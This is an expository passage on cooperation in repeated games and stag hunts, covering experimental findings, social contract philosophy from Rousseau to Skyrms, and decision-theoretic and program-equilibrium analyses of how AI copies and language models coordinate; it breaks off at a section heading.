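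Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 people and 32 combinations of payoffs and d, in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016; journal version 2018). Their survey explains why early experiments found that repetition made little difference. When Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced random endings in 1978, raising d from about 0.1 to 0.9 increased first-round cooperation only from 19 to 36 per cent, but their subjects played just one game under each condition. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that the same change would raise cooperation from 49 to 62 per cent in a first game and from 20 to 81 per cent in a fifteenth.

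The next table shows how well each threshold separates high from low cooperation in the first round.

| | 1st game | 7th game | 15th game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation isn't an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Cooperation is an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Cooperation isn't risk-dominant | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| Cooperation is risk-dominant | 54% | 56% | 63% |

The second threshold separates the two groups slightly better, with a gap of 43 points instead of 36 by the fifteenth game. But cooperation rates can differ widely between versions on the same side of a threshold. In two of the versions, for example, d was 7/8 and cooperation was risk-dominant. In one, a player gained a third of R − P by betraying a cooperator and lost the same amount by being betrayed. The belief threshold was about 0.05, and 86 per cent cooperated in the first round of the seventh game. In the other, the gain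 was half of R − P and the loss was three and a half times R − P. The belief threshold was 0.35, and only about a third cooperated.

When cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, people cooperated about as much as they do in one-shot dilemmas. When it was risk-dominant, cooperation rose as the belief threshold fell, but it became common only when that threshold was very low. Risk dominance had a weaker effect here than in the stag hunts that Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim studied, where the majority usually chose the risk-dominant action.

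The data can't show whether the belief threshold is the best predictor, because the distance between d and the second threshold predicts about as well, and the two measures are correlated at −0.92 across the experiments. Seventy-three per cent of the subjects came from papers by one or both of the survey's authors, though the main results also held in other researchers' data.

### Do people really choose between two plans?

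Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, gives the same four totals as grim trigger. Two tit-for-tat players always cooperate, and one who meets a constant defector loses only the first round. Always defecting, grim trigger and tit-for-tat together account for most behaviour in 15 of the 17 conditions for which the survey reports people's strategies.

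The result does change if a player punishes a defection with only two rounds of defection and then cooperates again. A constant defector exploits this player every third round instead of once. At d = 3/4 and R = 40, the expected loss from meeting a defector rises from 13 to about 22, while the loss from leaving the cooperative equilibrium falls from 35 to about 17. The belief threshold therefore rises from 0.27 to 0.57, and cooperation is no longer risk-dominant. With R = 48, the threshold is only 0.32, so cooperation is risk-dominant even under this more forgiving plan. This fits Blonski and Spagnolo's conclusion that players can be more forgiving when cooperation is less risky.

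Yves Breitmoser's *Cooperation, but no reciprocity* (2013) offers another explanation of why the second threshold predicts behaviour. It shows that above this threshold there is an equilibrium in which players cooperate after mutual cooperation, defect after mutual defection and otherwise randomise. If people play this way, the threshold could matter without anyone comparing grim trigger with constant defection. Dal Bó and Fréchette doubt that they do, because once players had some experience, five simple plans without randomisation matched every choice in 79 per cent of cases in games of three rounds or more. However, many of these games were short, which makes an exact match easier.

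The reduction also assumes that players care about their own payoffs. The survey's evidence mostly supports this. People who gave away more money in a separate task also cooperated more, but only in dilemmas where cooperation wasn't an equilibrium. When experimenters let players make their choice depend on whether the round was the last, players cooperated more in rounds that weren't the last.

### Mistakes and larger groups

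Grim trigger is a poor strategy when players make mistakes. In an experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, which the survey describes, a computer reversed each choice with probability 1/8 in most conditions, and players saw only the result. Two players using grim trigger would avoid a reversal in 77 per cent of rounds, so their cooperation would break down after about four rounds on average. People adapted by waiting for a second or third defection before punishing, or by returning to cooperation afterwards. Across the studies in the survey, strategies that open with cooperation and are more complex than grim trigger or tit-for-tat made up 51 per cent of behaviour with such noise and 15 per cent without it.

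Dal Bó and Pujals (2020), in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, give a theoretical reason for this. They studied populations in which successful strategies spread and players are patient but make rare mistakes. Some strategies have a large basin of attraction whatever they compete against, but no unforgiving strategy does.

The belief threshold from the two-plan table therefore doesn't carry over to noisy games, and Fudenberg and colleagues found no support for a version based on tit-for-tat. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2022), in *It's Payback Time*, reanalysed the same data with a plan called Payback, which resembles tit-for-tat but can be part of an equilibrium. Risk dominance calculated from Payback could explain the pattern of cooperation. Since they tested the plan on existing data, new experiments would be a stronger test.

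With more than two players, the gap between the two thresholds widens. Suppose each member of a group gets R if all cooperate, a defector gets T if everyone else cooperates and P otherwise, and a cooperator who meets any defector gets S. If all use grim trigger, cooperation is still an equilibrium when d is at least 0.40, regardless of the group's size. But at d = 3/4, a player needs to be at least 27 per cent sure that all the others will cooperate. In a group of four, a player who thinks the others all act alike is sure enough, but one who holds the equal-weights or the independent 50-50 belief is not. These beliefs also disagreed in the game with four hunters. The survey's 32 versions all had two players, so they can't resolve this disagreement.

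### Language models in repeated dilemmas

Experimenters would need to vary d or S to test whether language models follow the second threshold. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) instead multiplied all four payoffs (T = 10, R = 6, P = 2 and S = 0) by 0.1, 1 or 10. They had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large play ten-round dilemmas in English and Vietnamese.

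Both thresholds are ratios of payoff differences, so multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves them unchanged. Yet Huynh and colleagues report that cooperation was sensitive to incentives, and that the language of the prompt sometimes affected it as much as the choice of model did. If the change in scale alone affected cooperation, something other than the thresholds influenced the models' choices. The direction of any effect is harder to interpret, because the paper's text describes option A as defection while its main payoff table makes A the cooperative option.

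Fixing the length at ten rounds also removes d. If both players know which round is last, they should defect in that round, then in the one before it, and so on back to the first. People still often cooperate early in such games, and Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) found that the size of the basin of attraction is an important factor in how much they do. For the ten-round game, the four totals are 60, 18, 28 and 20, so the belief threshold is only 2/34, or about 0.06. A player guided by this threshold would cooperate in the first round at all three payoff scales. Huynh and colleagues also found that the models moved towards defection near the end.

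In a second game, three models could each contribute 10 to a common pot, which the program multiplied by 1.1, 2 or 2.9 and shared equally. The loss from contributing alone equals the gain from being the only one to hold back, and both fall from 6.33 at the lowest multiplier to 0.33 at the highest. More cooperation at a higher multiplier would therefore be consistent with either threshold.

Changing S alone would distinguish a model that cooperates whenever cooperation is an equilibrium from one that follows risk dominance. In the example with T = 50 and d = 3/4, lowering S from 12 to −13 raises the belief threshold from 0.27 to 0.52. The first model would keep cooperating, while the second would start to defect. Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo found that such changes affect how much people cooperate.

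## The stag hunt as a model of the social contract

Philosophers wrote about stag hunts and about repetition as a reason to cooperate long before game theory existed. They were trying to explain how people came to live together under shared rules. One traditional answer is a social contract, a real or imagined agreement among everyone who lives under them.

### Rousseau's hunters

Rousseau told the story of the hunt in his *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), as part of a conjectural history of early humans. These people lived mostly alone but sometimes joined forces to meet a common need, in groups that imposed no obligations and broke up once the need had passed. In a deer hunt, each man understood that he had to stay at his post. But if a hare ran past, he chased it without scruple and cared little that his companions would lose the deer.

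Rousseau's hunters abandon the stag because they give no thought even to the next day, whereas hunters in the modern game abandon it because they doubt each other. Rousseau's hunters prefer a hare within reach to a share of a deer later. Suppose a hunter in the 4-3-0 game values a later share of the stag at only 70 per cent of its full worth. Staying is then worth at most 2.8 to him and the hare is worth 3, so he takes the hare even if he is certain that the others will stay. Hunting stag is no longer an equilibrium, and more trust between the hunters wouldn't make it one.

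Rousseau's hunters can change their minds halfway through the hunt, while players in the modern game choose once and at the same time. Skyrms noted that Rousseau didn't say what a hare was worth or how likely the hunt was to succeed if everyone stayed.

### Hume's rowers and Hobbes's Foole

David Hume's examples are closer to the modern game. In his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), two men row a boat together "by an agreement or convention", though they have made each other no promises. Skyrms reads this as a stag hunt because a man who rows alone wastes his effort.

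*Evolution and the Social Contract* (Skyrms, 2007) changes the details of the boat example to show how easily one kind of problem becomes another. The table gives one man's payoffs.

| Boat | If the other rows | If the other rests | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two oars each, and a hot dinner across the lake | Row 3, rest 2 | Row 1, rest 0 | Cooperation is easy |
| One oar each, side by side | Row 3, rest 2 | Row 1, rest 2 | Stag hunt |
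| Two oars each, no dinner, and both men are tired | Row 3, rest 4 | Row 1, rest 2 | Prisoner's dilemma |

Hume also described two neighbours who want to drain a meadow. They can agree because each knows the other's mind and sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. Hume thought a thousand people could never manage it. With the 4-3-0 payoffs, each of two neighbours needs to be 75 per cent sure that the other will work. If the project needed all thousand people and they decided independently, each would have to be about 99.97 per cent likely to work for any one of them to be 75 per cent sure of all the rest. But Hume added that each of the thousand would look for an excuse to leave the work to the others. Because this is free riding, the thousand-person case isn't purely a stag hunt.

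In *Leviathan* (1651), a "Foole" claims that breaking a covenant can be reasonable. Thomas Hobbes replied that people who have united for their defence would accept such a man only by mistake. Skyrms took this to mean that the Foole overlooks the future, and repetition can turn a dilemma into a stag hunt. In Skyrms's version, with a 60 per cent chance of another round, grim trigger is better than always defecting only for someone who is at least two-thirds sure that the other person will use it too. Hobbes's reply therefore won't persuade a Foole who expects others to defect.

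Skyrms added that a player who follows maximin, the rule John Rawls recommended for choosing a social contract, would behave like the Foole. (This is a little unfair to Rawls, who meant the rule for choosing principles of justice and assumed that people would then comply with them.)

### From the state of nature to the contract

In his 2001 address and his 2004 book, Skyrms argued that the whole problem of adopting a social contract is a stag hunt. The state of nature, the condition of people without shared rules, must be an equilibrium, or people could easily leave it. The contract must also be an equilibrium, or it would collapse. Each person can either work to set up the contract, at the risk of wasted effort, or carry on as before without that risk. The state of nature is therefore the hare equilibrium and the contract is the stag equilibrium. Following the economist Ken Binmore, Skyrms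 applied the same reasoning to reform, with the status quo as hare and the proposed change as stag.

The contract is payoff dominant, so everyone has a reason to want it: each person's payoff is 4 with it and 3 without it. But having no contract is risk dominant, so people may fail to establish one and can lose one they already have. With a threshold of 3/4, about three times as many people must change course together to set up the contract as to undo it.

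A miserable state of nature can make the contract easier or harder to reach. If the payoff from hunting hare were only 1, the belief threshold would fall to 1/4. But Hobbes also warned that someone who keeps a covenant first, with no assurance that the other will follow, betrays himself to his enemy. If hunting stag alone therefore had a payoff of −10 instead of 0, and the hare payoff stayed at 1, the threshold would rise to 11/14, about 79 per cent.

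Skyrms thought that philosophers had paid too much attention to the prisoner's dilemma and too little to the stag hunt. In a large population that plays a one-shot dilemma with random partners, cooperators and defectors meet the same mix of people, so defectors always do better. Cooperation can therefore be explained only if the game is different or cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance. Skyrms showed that under two well-known explanations of this kind, the players face a stag hunt.

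One is repetition, and the other is John Maynard Smith's model of mice in haystacks. In Skyrms's simple version, two mice settle in each haystack and play a dilemma, and their payoffs are the number of offspring they have. Two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a defector paired with a cooperator gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Their offspring do the same until the farmer tears the haystack down. After two generations, each founder has this many descendants:

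| | Other founder cooperates | Other founder defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates** | 4 | 0 |
| **Defects** | 3 | 1 |

This is a stag hunt with a threshold of 1/2. Skyrms wrote that defectors would take over from an equal split, but with these numbers an equal split produces an exact tie. A third generation would raise the 4 to 8 and lower the threshold to 1/6. The model explains how cooperation can survive once it is common, but not how it became common, so Skyrms regarded the move from hare to stag as the remaining problem.

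### Location, signals and association

When nearly everyone hunts hare, hunting hare has the higher payoff, so any process that favours higher payoffs leads back to hare hunting. Skyrms looked for conditions in which a few stag hunters could still prosper, and he grouped these conditions in his book under location, signals and association.

Location concerns who plays with whom. Stag hunting can spread when people copy successful hunters from outside their own circle of partners. In another model, which Skyrms adapted from Matthew Jackson and Alison Watts, a central Huntsman hunts separately with each of the others, who hunt only with him. Everyone chooses a best response to the previous round, but the Huntsman reconsiders much less often. If everyone hunts hare and he happens to switch to stag, the others do best to follow, and they are all hunting stag by the time he reconsiders. If he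 later switches back to hare, they follow him again. Because one person's switch can move the whole group in either direction, the group spends about half its time hunting stag, even though hare is risk-dominant.

Signals can help stag hunters recognise each other. Arthur Robson imagined newcomers joining a population of hare hunters with a signal nobody else uses, a "secret handshake". They hunt stag with anyone who gives the signal and hare with everyone else. In the 4-3-0 game, newcomers who make up a share s of the population average 3 + s, while hare hunters get 3, so the newcomers do better however few they are. If they hunted stag with everyone, they would average only 4s.

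Impostors, who give the signal and then hunt hare, make this harder. A newcomer gets 0 from hunting with an impostor, so newcomers do better than hare hunters only if they outnumber impostors by more than three to one. The threshold of 3/4 therefore still applies, but only among people who give the signal. Impostors gain nothing from the deception in the 4-3-0 game, although they would in Aumann's.

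Once everyone hunts stag, the signal no longer distinguishes anyone and can disappear without harm. Skyrms found in *Signals, Evolution and the Explanatory Power of Transient Information* that such temporary information can greatly change the range of starting points from which a population reaches each equilibrium. Kevin Zollman combined signals with location in *Talking to Neighbors*. If people play only with their neighbours, the signal has to be unused only in their own area, which is much more plausible than it being unused across the whole population.

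Association means choosing one's partners. In *A Dynamic Model of Social Network Formation*, Skyrms and Pemantle studied hunters who learn whom to visit. Each hunter starts with a weight of 1 for every other hunter and visits them with probabilities proportional to these weights. After two hunters hunt together, each adds their own payoff to their weight for the other. The payoffs are those of the 4-3-0 game divided by 4, so a shared stag adds 1, a hare adds 0.75 and a failed stag hunt adds nothing.

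Suppose there are five stag hunters and five hare hunters. A stag hunter's first visit is to another stag hunter with probability 4/9. After 40 successful hunts, its weights for the other stag hunters total 44 and its weights for the hare hunters still total 5, so the probability is 44/49, or 90 per cent. Hare hunters get the same payoff from any partner, but they also end up with each other, because stag hunters stop visiting them while other hare hunters keep coming.

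Skyrms and Pemantle then let hunters occasionally switch to whichever action had done better in the previous round. When the chance of a switch was 10 per cent per round, everyone ended up hunting stag in 22 per cent of the simulations and hare in the rest. Lowering the chance to 1 per cent raised the share ending in stag hunting to 71 per cent. Slower switching gives the stag hunters time to find each other before anyone compares results. But the outcome also depends on how quickly hunters learn whom to visit. With starting weights of 1,000 instead of 1, forty successful hunts would hardly change whom a hunter visits, and everyone ended up hunting stag in fewer than 1 per cent of the simulations at either switching rate.

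The outcome also depends on whether hunters copy others. Skyrms reported that if they instead choose a best response to the last partner they met, the group splits permanently into stag hunters and hare hunters who never deal with each other.

Pemantle and Skyrms, in *Network formation by reinforcement learning*, tested a version in which each hunter picks two companions and only three stag hunters together can catch a stag. There were six stag hunters and six hare hunters, and none ever changed what they hunted. The stag hunters soon learned to pick each other. When hunters halved the weight of past payoffs every round, the chance that a stag hunter would pick a hare hunter fell below 0.5% within 50 rounds in all 1,000 trials. Hare hunters took longer to stop picking stag hunters, and in 384 of the trials at least one was still doing so after 10,000 rounds.

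Skyrms (2008), in *Trust, risk, and the social contract*, concluded from models of this kind that we can explain how Hume's neighbours drain their meadow without assuming an inborn tendency to trust. The simulated hunters start out visiting everyone equally and then just repeat what has been rewarded. An experiment by Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio, which Skyrms described, provides some evidence from people. Subjects played a series of stag hunts with changing payoffs and labels, so they couldn't repeat a familiar action, but they still converged on the payoff-dominant one.

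### Who gets the larger share?

In the 4-3-0 game, both hunters get the same share of the stag. People making a real contract also have to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperation. Suppose two people get 3 each in the state of nature. One possible contract gives them 5 and 4, another gives them 4 and 5, and they get nothing if they try to set up different contracts. Both contracts payoff-dominate the state of nature, but neither payoff-dominates the other. Risk dominance doesn't rank them either, because the products of their deviation losses are equal.

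Binmore's theory centres on how people choose among many possible equilibria. He sees a social contract as a shared understanding that lets them coordinate on one equilibrium, and fairness as a way of choosing which one. In his theory, people bargain as if they didn't know which position they would occupy. The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf likewise treats justice as a set of conventions for people whose interests partly conflict.

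Skyrms's 2004 book has a chapter on bargaining, and he later treated producing a surplus and dividing it as two separate games before combining them. But the division also affects how much trust the contract requires. Suppose the hunters in the 4-3-0 game can divide the stag's total value of 8 as they like. With an equal split, each needs to be at least 75 per cent sure that the other will hunt stag before joining. If one gets 4.8 and the other 3.2, both still do better than by hunting hare, but the hunter with the larger share needs to be only 62.5 per cent sure, while the other needs to be about 94 per cent sure. The product of the deviation losses at the stag equilibrium falls from 1 to 0.36.

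### Problems that really are dilemmas

Some people would rather rest while others row, even when they are sure the others will help, so their problem is not a lack of trust. Skyrms accepted this, and his third boat is an example. He also noted that his repeated prisoner's dilemma is still a dilemma if the chance of another round is below one half.

The difference between a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt matters for keeping a social contract as well as for making one. If cooperators in a prisoner's dilemma do well only because they mostly meet each other, cooperation will decline when they start to meet people at random. In a stag hunt, the same change does no harm once everyone cooperates, because a lone hare hunter does worse than the stag hunters. People who mistake a prisoner's dilemma for a stag hunt may therefore be too quick to abandon the arrangements that protect cooperation.

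### Explaining a contract without justifying it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* (1996) describes the tradition's basic idea as moral. Agreement among the people who live under a set of arrangements is supposed to show that the arrangements are legitimate, just or binding. A simulation can't show this, because a hunter who copies a successful neighbour hasn't agreed to anything, and a practice can spread without being just.

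Skyrms wrote that an evolutionary analysis of the social contract "does not tell you what to do", and that existing contracts are "not altogether admirable". He applied the same methods to spite, behaviour that harms others at a cost to oneself. For example, some *E. coli* bacteria produce a poison that kills other strains, although making it slows their own reproduction. These bacteria can't take over a well-stirred beaker, but a clump of them can take over a petri dish. Local interaction can explain the spread of spite as well as cooperation, so explaining an outcome this way doesn't show that it is legitimate.

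The models also explain less history than they might seem to. *On the Original Contract* stresses the word "can" in Skyrms's conclusion about how cooperation arises, and suggests that gene sequence data may shed light on how cooperation evolved. The models are still relevant to justification in one way, because a contract that people would abandon as soon as they adopted it is a poor proposal, however fair.

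In his 1748 essay *Of the Original Contract*, Hume compared a poor man who stays in his country with someone who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. He argued that neither has agreed to the authority he lives under. In the 4-3-0 game, too, everyone may hunt hare for generations although nobody chose this arrangement and all would prefer that everyone hunt stag. Each hunter's choice shows only what that hunter expects of the rest. An institution's long survival therefore doesn't show that people approve of it, and a reformer may have to change what people expect of each other more than what they want.

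## Coordination between copies and similar agents

In the models so far, each hunter had to guess the choice of someone who might reason differently. But if a computer program always gives the same output for the same input, two copies that receive the same input will make the same choice. In the 4-3-0 game, either both copies hunt stag and get 4 each, or both hunt hare and get 3 each. Neither can end up hunting stag alone, so neither can get the payoff of 0 that makes stag risky.

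A developer who writes the program for both sides should make it hunt stag. If a copy has to work out its own choice, the answer is less obvious, because it doesn't control the other copy.

### Superrationality and two theories of choice

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, gave the name superrationality to reasoning that relies on this likeness. Players in identical positions who reason equally well should expect to reach the same conclusion, so each needs to compare only the outcomes in which they act alike. In a prisoner's dilemma, they compare 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperate. In the 4-3-0 game, they compare 4 with 3 and hunt stag. Hofstadter never published a full theory, but a summary on LessWrong, an online forum, describes the principle as reasoning as if you controlled the other player's policy. Unlike team reasoning, superrationality doesn't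 require the players to share a goal.

Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to act. In evidential decision theory, an action's value is the payoff a player should expect on learning that they have chosen it. A copy that hunts stag has excellent evidence that the other copy is hunting stag too, so stag is worth 4 and hare is worth 3. In causal decision theory, only what the action brings about matters. One copy's choice doesn't cause the other's, so a causal reasoner uses the same probability that the other copy hunts stag when evaluating both actions.

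In the prisoner's dilemma, the two theories imply opposite choices for an agent playing against its exact copy. A causal reasoner defects even when certain that the copy will do the same, because defecting yields 1 more whatever the copy does. The difference matters less in the stag hunt because stag is the best response to stag, so a causal reasoner who expects the copy to hunt stag will hunt stag as well.

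A causal reasoner can still end up hunting hare with a copy, because knowing that the other player is a copy reinforces the reasoner's initial leaning. Suppose the reasoner starts out thinking that the copy is 50 per cent likely to hunt stag. This is below the 75 per cent needed to make stag the better choice, so the reasoner leans towards hare. That leaning is evidence that the copy is leaning the same way, which makes hare look even better. A reasoner who starts at 80 per cent moves towards stag instead.

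### When the likeness is only partial

Suppose that with probability c the other hunter's choice matches this hunter's, whichever it is, and that otherwise the other hunts stag with probability q. If this hunter chooses stag, the other also does so with probability c + (1 − c)q. A hare is worth 3 in every case, so stag is at least as good when

c + (1 − c)q ≥ 3/4.

| q, the chance of stag without a match | Lowest c at which stag is as good as hare |
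|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.38 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 |
| 0.75 or more | 0 |

Using this formula to choose between the actions requires evidential decision theory, because it means treating the hunter's own choice as evidence about the other's. With c = 0.8 and q = 0.5, the other hunts stag with probability 0.9 if this hunter does, and with probability 0.1 if not. The expected payoff is 3.6 for stag and 3 for hare, so an evidential reasoner chooses stag.

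A causal reasoner can use the same numbers differently. If they are sure they will hunt stag, they expect the other to hunt stag with probability 0.9 and have no reason to switch. If they are sure they will hunt hare, they expect the other to hunt stag with probability only 0.1, so they have no reason to switch then either. For a causal reasoner, the formula therefore shows when a plan to hunt stag is stable, but a plan to hunt hare can be stable too.

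The theories differ more in games where a hare hunter also gains when the other player hunts stag. In the next table, q is 1/2 and the payoffs are from earlier examples.

| Game | Evidential reasoner prefers stag when c is at least | Causal reasoner's plan to hunt stag is stable when c is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 4-3-0 game | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Aumann's game | 3/5 | 3/4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma ("stag" means cooperation) | 1/2 | Never |

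In Aumann's game, a player's choice to hunt hare is evidence that a similar player will also hunt hare, which lowers the payoff the first player can expect. Only an evidential reasoner counts this as a reason against hunting hare.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) bases an equilibrium concept on similar reasoning. Players start from a common plan, and a player who considers leaving it expects each of the others to make the same change with probability b and otherwise to keep to the plan. At b = 0 this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and at b = 1 only the best outcome in which everyone acts alike can be an equilibrium. In the 4-3-0 game, a hunter who switches from hare to stag has an expected payoff of 4b, so hunting hare together stops being an equilibrium once b exceeds 3/4, while hunting stag together remains an equilibrium at every b. The paper uses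 a stag hunt with payoffs of 5, 3 and 0, for which the threshold is 3/5.

They present the concept as a description of how language models behave, and leave open whether an ideally rational agent should reason this way. According to Kundu and colleagues, Anthropic's evaluations of its model Claude Opus 4.7 found that more capable models tended to view evidential decision theory more favourably. If that trend holds, the formula should predict models' behaviour more accurately as they become more capable.

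Larger groups need much more similarity to leave the hare equilibrium if hunters respond independently. If four hunters must all take part and each of the other three follows one hunter's switch to stag with probability b, the hare equilibrium holds until b³ reaches 3/4, at b ≈ 0.91. With ten hunters, b must reach about 0.97. If the others are exact copies of one another, they all switch or all stay, so b = 3/4 is again enough.

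### Programs that read each other

Players who can inspect each other's programs don't need evidential reasoning, because a change to one program can cause the other to act differently. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes games of this kind, which Ariel Rubinstein studied in 1998 and Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004. Each player submits a program that takes the other program's source code as input and outputs an action. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only their own program.

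The simplest useful program for a stag hunt compares its own text with the text of the other player's program, hunts stag if they are identical, and otherwise hunts hare. The table gives one player's payoff when the only alternative to this program is one that always hunts hare.

| | Other checks for a copy | Other always hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Check for a copy** | 4 | 3 |
| **Always hunt hare** | 3 | 3 |

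The program that checks for a copy never does worse than the other one and sometimes does better. The belief threshold, which was 3/4 when the hunters chose their actions directly, falls to zero, because a player with any hope of meeting a copy gains by submitting the checker. (Robson's secret handshake removed the risk in the same way, as long as there were no impostors.)

The worse equilibrium, in which both players hunt hare, still exists. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves that every pure Nash equilibrium of the original game is also a program equilibrium, since each player can submit a program that ignores its input. If both players submit programs that always hunt hare, neither gains by switching to another program. But neither loses by switching to the checker, so this equilibrium is no longer strict.

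Letting programs read each other's code also creates new equilibria. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem, which shows that players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them at least what they could guarantee alone. In the 4-3-0 game, each player can guarantee 3 by hunting hare. Two programs could therefore each hunt stag with probability 0.9 against the expected partner, for an average of 3.54, and hunt hare against any other program. A player who submitted a different program would get at most 3. All of these equilibria give each player at least 3, but many give less than the 4 each would get if both always hunted stag.

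Comparing texts is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two programs built on the same idea won't match if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. In the 4-3-0 game, both would then hunt hare and get 3. If ten versions of the checker were equally common, each would average 3.1. Mismatches lose most of the possible gain, but they never leave either program hunting stag alone.

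Other programs consider what the opponent will do instead of how its code is written. One kind hunts stag if it can prove that the other program will hunt stag, and otherwise hunts hare. Two such programs will both hunt stag rather than wait for each other forever, because of a theorem of logic by Martin Löb. If a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. Here, the system can prove that both programs would hunt stag if there were a proof that they do, so it can prove that they hunt stag. The 2016 paper extends the argument to programs with limited computing time, and its results hold for many pairs of different programs.

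*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) analyses another kind of program, one that simulates its opponent. Adapted to the stag hunt, it hunts stag without running a simulation with a small probability e, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain eventually reaches a program that hunts stag without simulating, so every program in the chain hunts stag. With e = 0.01, the chain has 100 links on average. Against a program that always hunts hare, the simulator's average payoff is 2.97, so the extra robustness lowers its payoff very little. With three players, however, each simulation would start nearly two more on average, and the number could grow without end.

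### Seeing only a measure of likeness

Few real agents can read each other's full code. To do so, a neural network would need to take in another network at least as large as itself. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) gave the agents only a number that measures how different their policies are. An agent might hunt stag if this number is below a cutoff and hare if it is above.

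Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, with a suitable measure of how much they differ, players can sustain every outcome that gives each of them more than they could guarantee alone, even without full access to each other's code. In the stag hunt, a measure that identifies copies without error makes hunting stag as safe as the program that compares texts does. Hunting hare together remains an equilibrium, because both players can submit policies that ignore the measure. If the measure carries no information, the equilibria are the same as in the original game.

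A noisy measure of similarity brings back some of the risk. In a prisoner's dilemma example from Oesterheld and colleagues, each policy has a cutoff, and each agent sees the gap between the two cutoffs plus its own random error between 0 and 1. We can apply the same measure to the 4-3-0 game. If both hunters use cutoff t, each hunts stag with probability t, and their average payoff is 4t² + 3(1 − t). A hunter can guarantee 3 by always hunting hare, so a shared cutoff above zero is an equilibrium only if t is at least 3/4. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the benefit of the other's cooperation is at least twice the cost of cooperating, any shared cutoff above 0 and up to 1 is an equilibrium.

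A small difference in cutoffs can also reduce a hunter's payoff considerably. If one hunter uses 0.8 and the other uses 1, they hunt stag with probabilities 0.6 and 0.8. The first averages 3.12 and the second only 2.52, which is less than the 3 it would get by always hunting hare.

Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that, under some conditions, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff. One condition is that each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, whatever the other player does. The stag hunt doesn't meet this condition, because a player who switches from hare to stag gains 1 if the other hunts stag but loses 3 if the other hunts hare. The theorem would add little here even if it applied, since both hunting stag is already clearly the best outcome and the theorem wouldn't rule out the equilibrium in which both hunt hare.

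Learning doesn't automatically lead to such policies. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a complex version of the prisoner's dilemma, with each network repeatedly adapting to the other. All 26 runs from random starting points ended close to mutual defection. When they pretrained the networks to do well against copies of themselves and against random opponents, 26 of 28 runs reached a partly cooperative equilibrium. The average payoff was −2.77, compared with −1 for full cooperation and −5 for mutual defection.

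### How alike are agents built on the same model?

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with groups of agents built on the company's Claude models. In one, 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 of them named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer or a compiler that can compile itself. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time.

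Anthropic expects agents in real-world use to vary more, because they will have different contexts and won't all be Claude. Its study gives counts and examples but no general measure of similarity.

The counts also do not show that one agent's choice was linked to another's, because a shared habit is enough to explain the result. Eighteen of the 30 agents chose the same name, so about 35 per cent of all pairs matched on it. If each agent had independently chosen that name 60 per cent of the time, 36 per cent of pairs would be expected to match on it.

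A hunter can learn from its own choice how a copy is likely to act only if it is uncertain how often copies hunt stag. Suppose each copy independently hunts stag at the same unknown rate, and every rate from 0 to 100 per cent seems equally likely. A copy that finds itself choosing stag should then raise its estimate of the probability that the other does too from 1/2 to 2/3, as under the equal-weights belief for larger groups. This is still below the 3/4 needed to make stag the better choice. If the copy already knows that the rate is 60 per cent, its own choice doesn't change its estimate, and hare remains the better choice.

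Kundu and colleagues measured similarity directly by giving five models from four companies the same test questions and comparing their answers. On questions about personality, moral choices and decision theory, most agreement scores were between 62 and 99 per cent. Agreement was much lower on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. But when the models read each other's answers and explanations to that exam and judged how similar they were, they still gave high scores.

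An agreement rate can't replace c in the formula, because some agreement happens by chance. If agents choose each of two actions half the time, they would agree half the time by chance, so an agreement rate of 75 per cent corresponds to a c of only 0.5. If each independently picks the same action 90 per cent of the time, they agree 82 per cent of the time even though c is zero.

Kundu and colleagues also tested how nine models respond to a similarity score in the prompt. In a prisoner's dilemma, six always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, often on the causal ground that defection was dominant. In the stag hunt, the models already hunted stag often without a score, so mainly low scores changed their choices. Claude Haiku 4.5 hunted stag less often at scores below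 80 per cent than with no score, but still at least half the time.

The models were poor at judging whether a score was relevant. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated more at high scores even when the prompt said that the scores came from dice rolls or coin tosses. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored such scores, but at a score of 100 per cent they still cooperated in about 25 and 67 per cent of cases respectively. A model that treats a meaningless score as c may hunt stag with a partner that is no more likely than a stranger to do the same.

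### What can separate two copies

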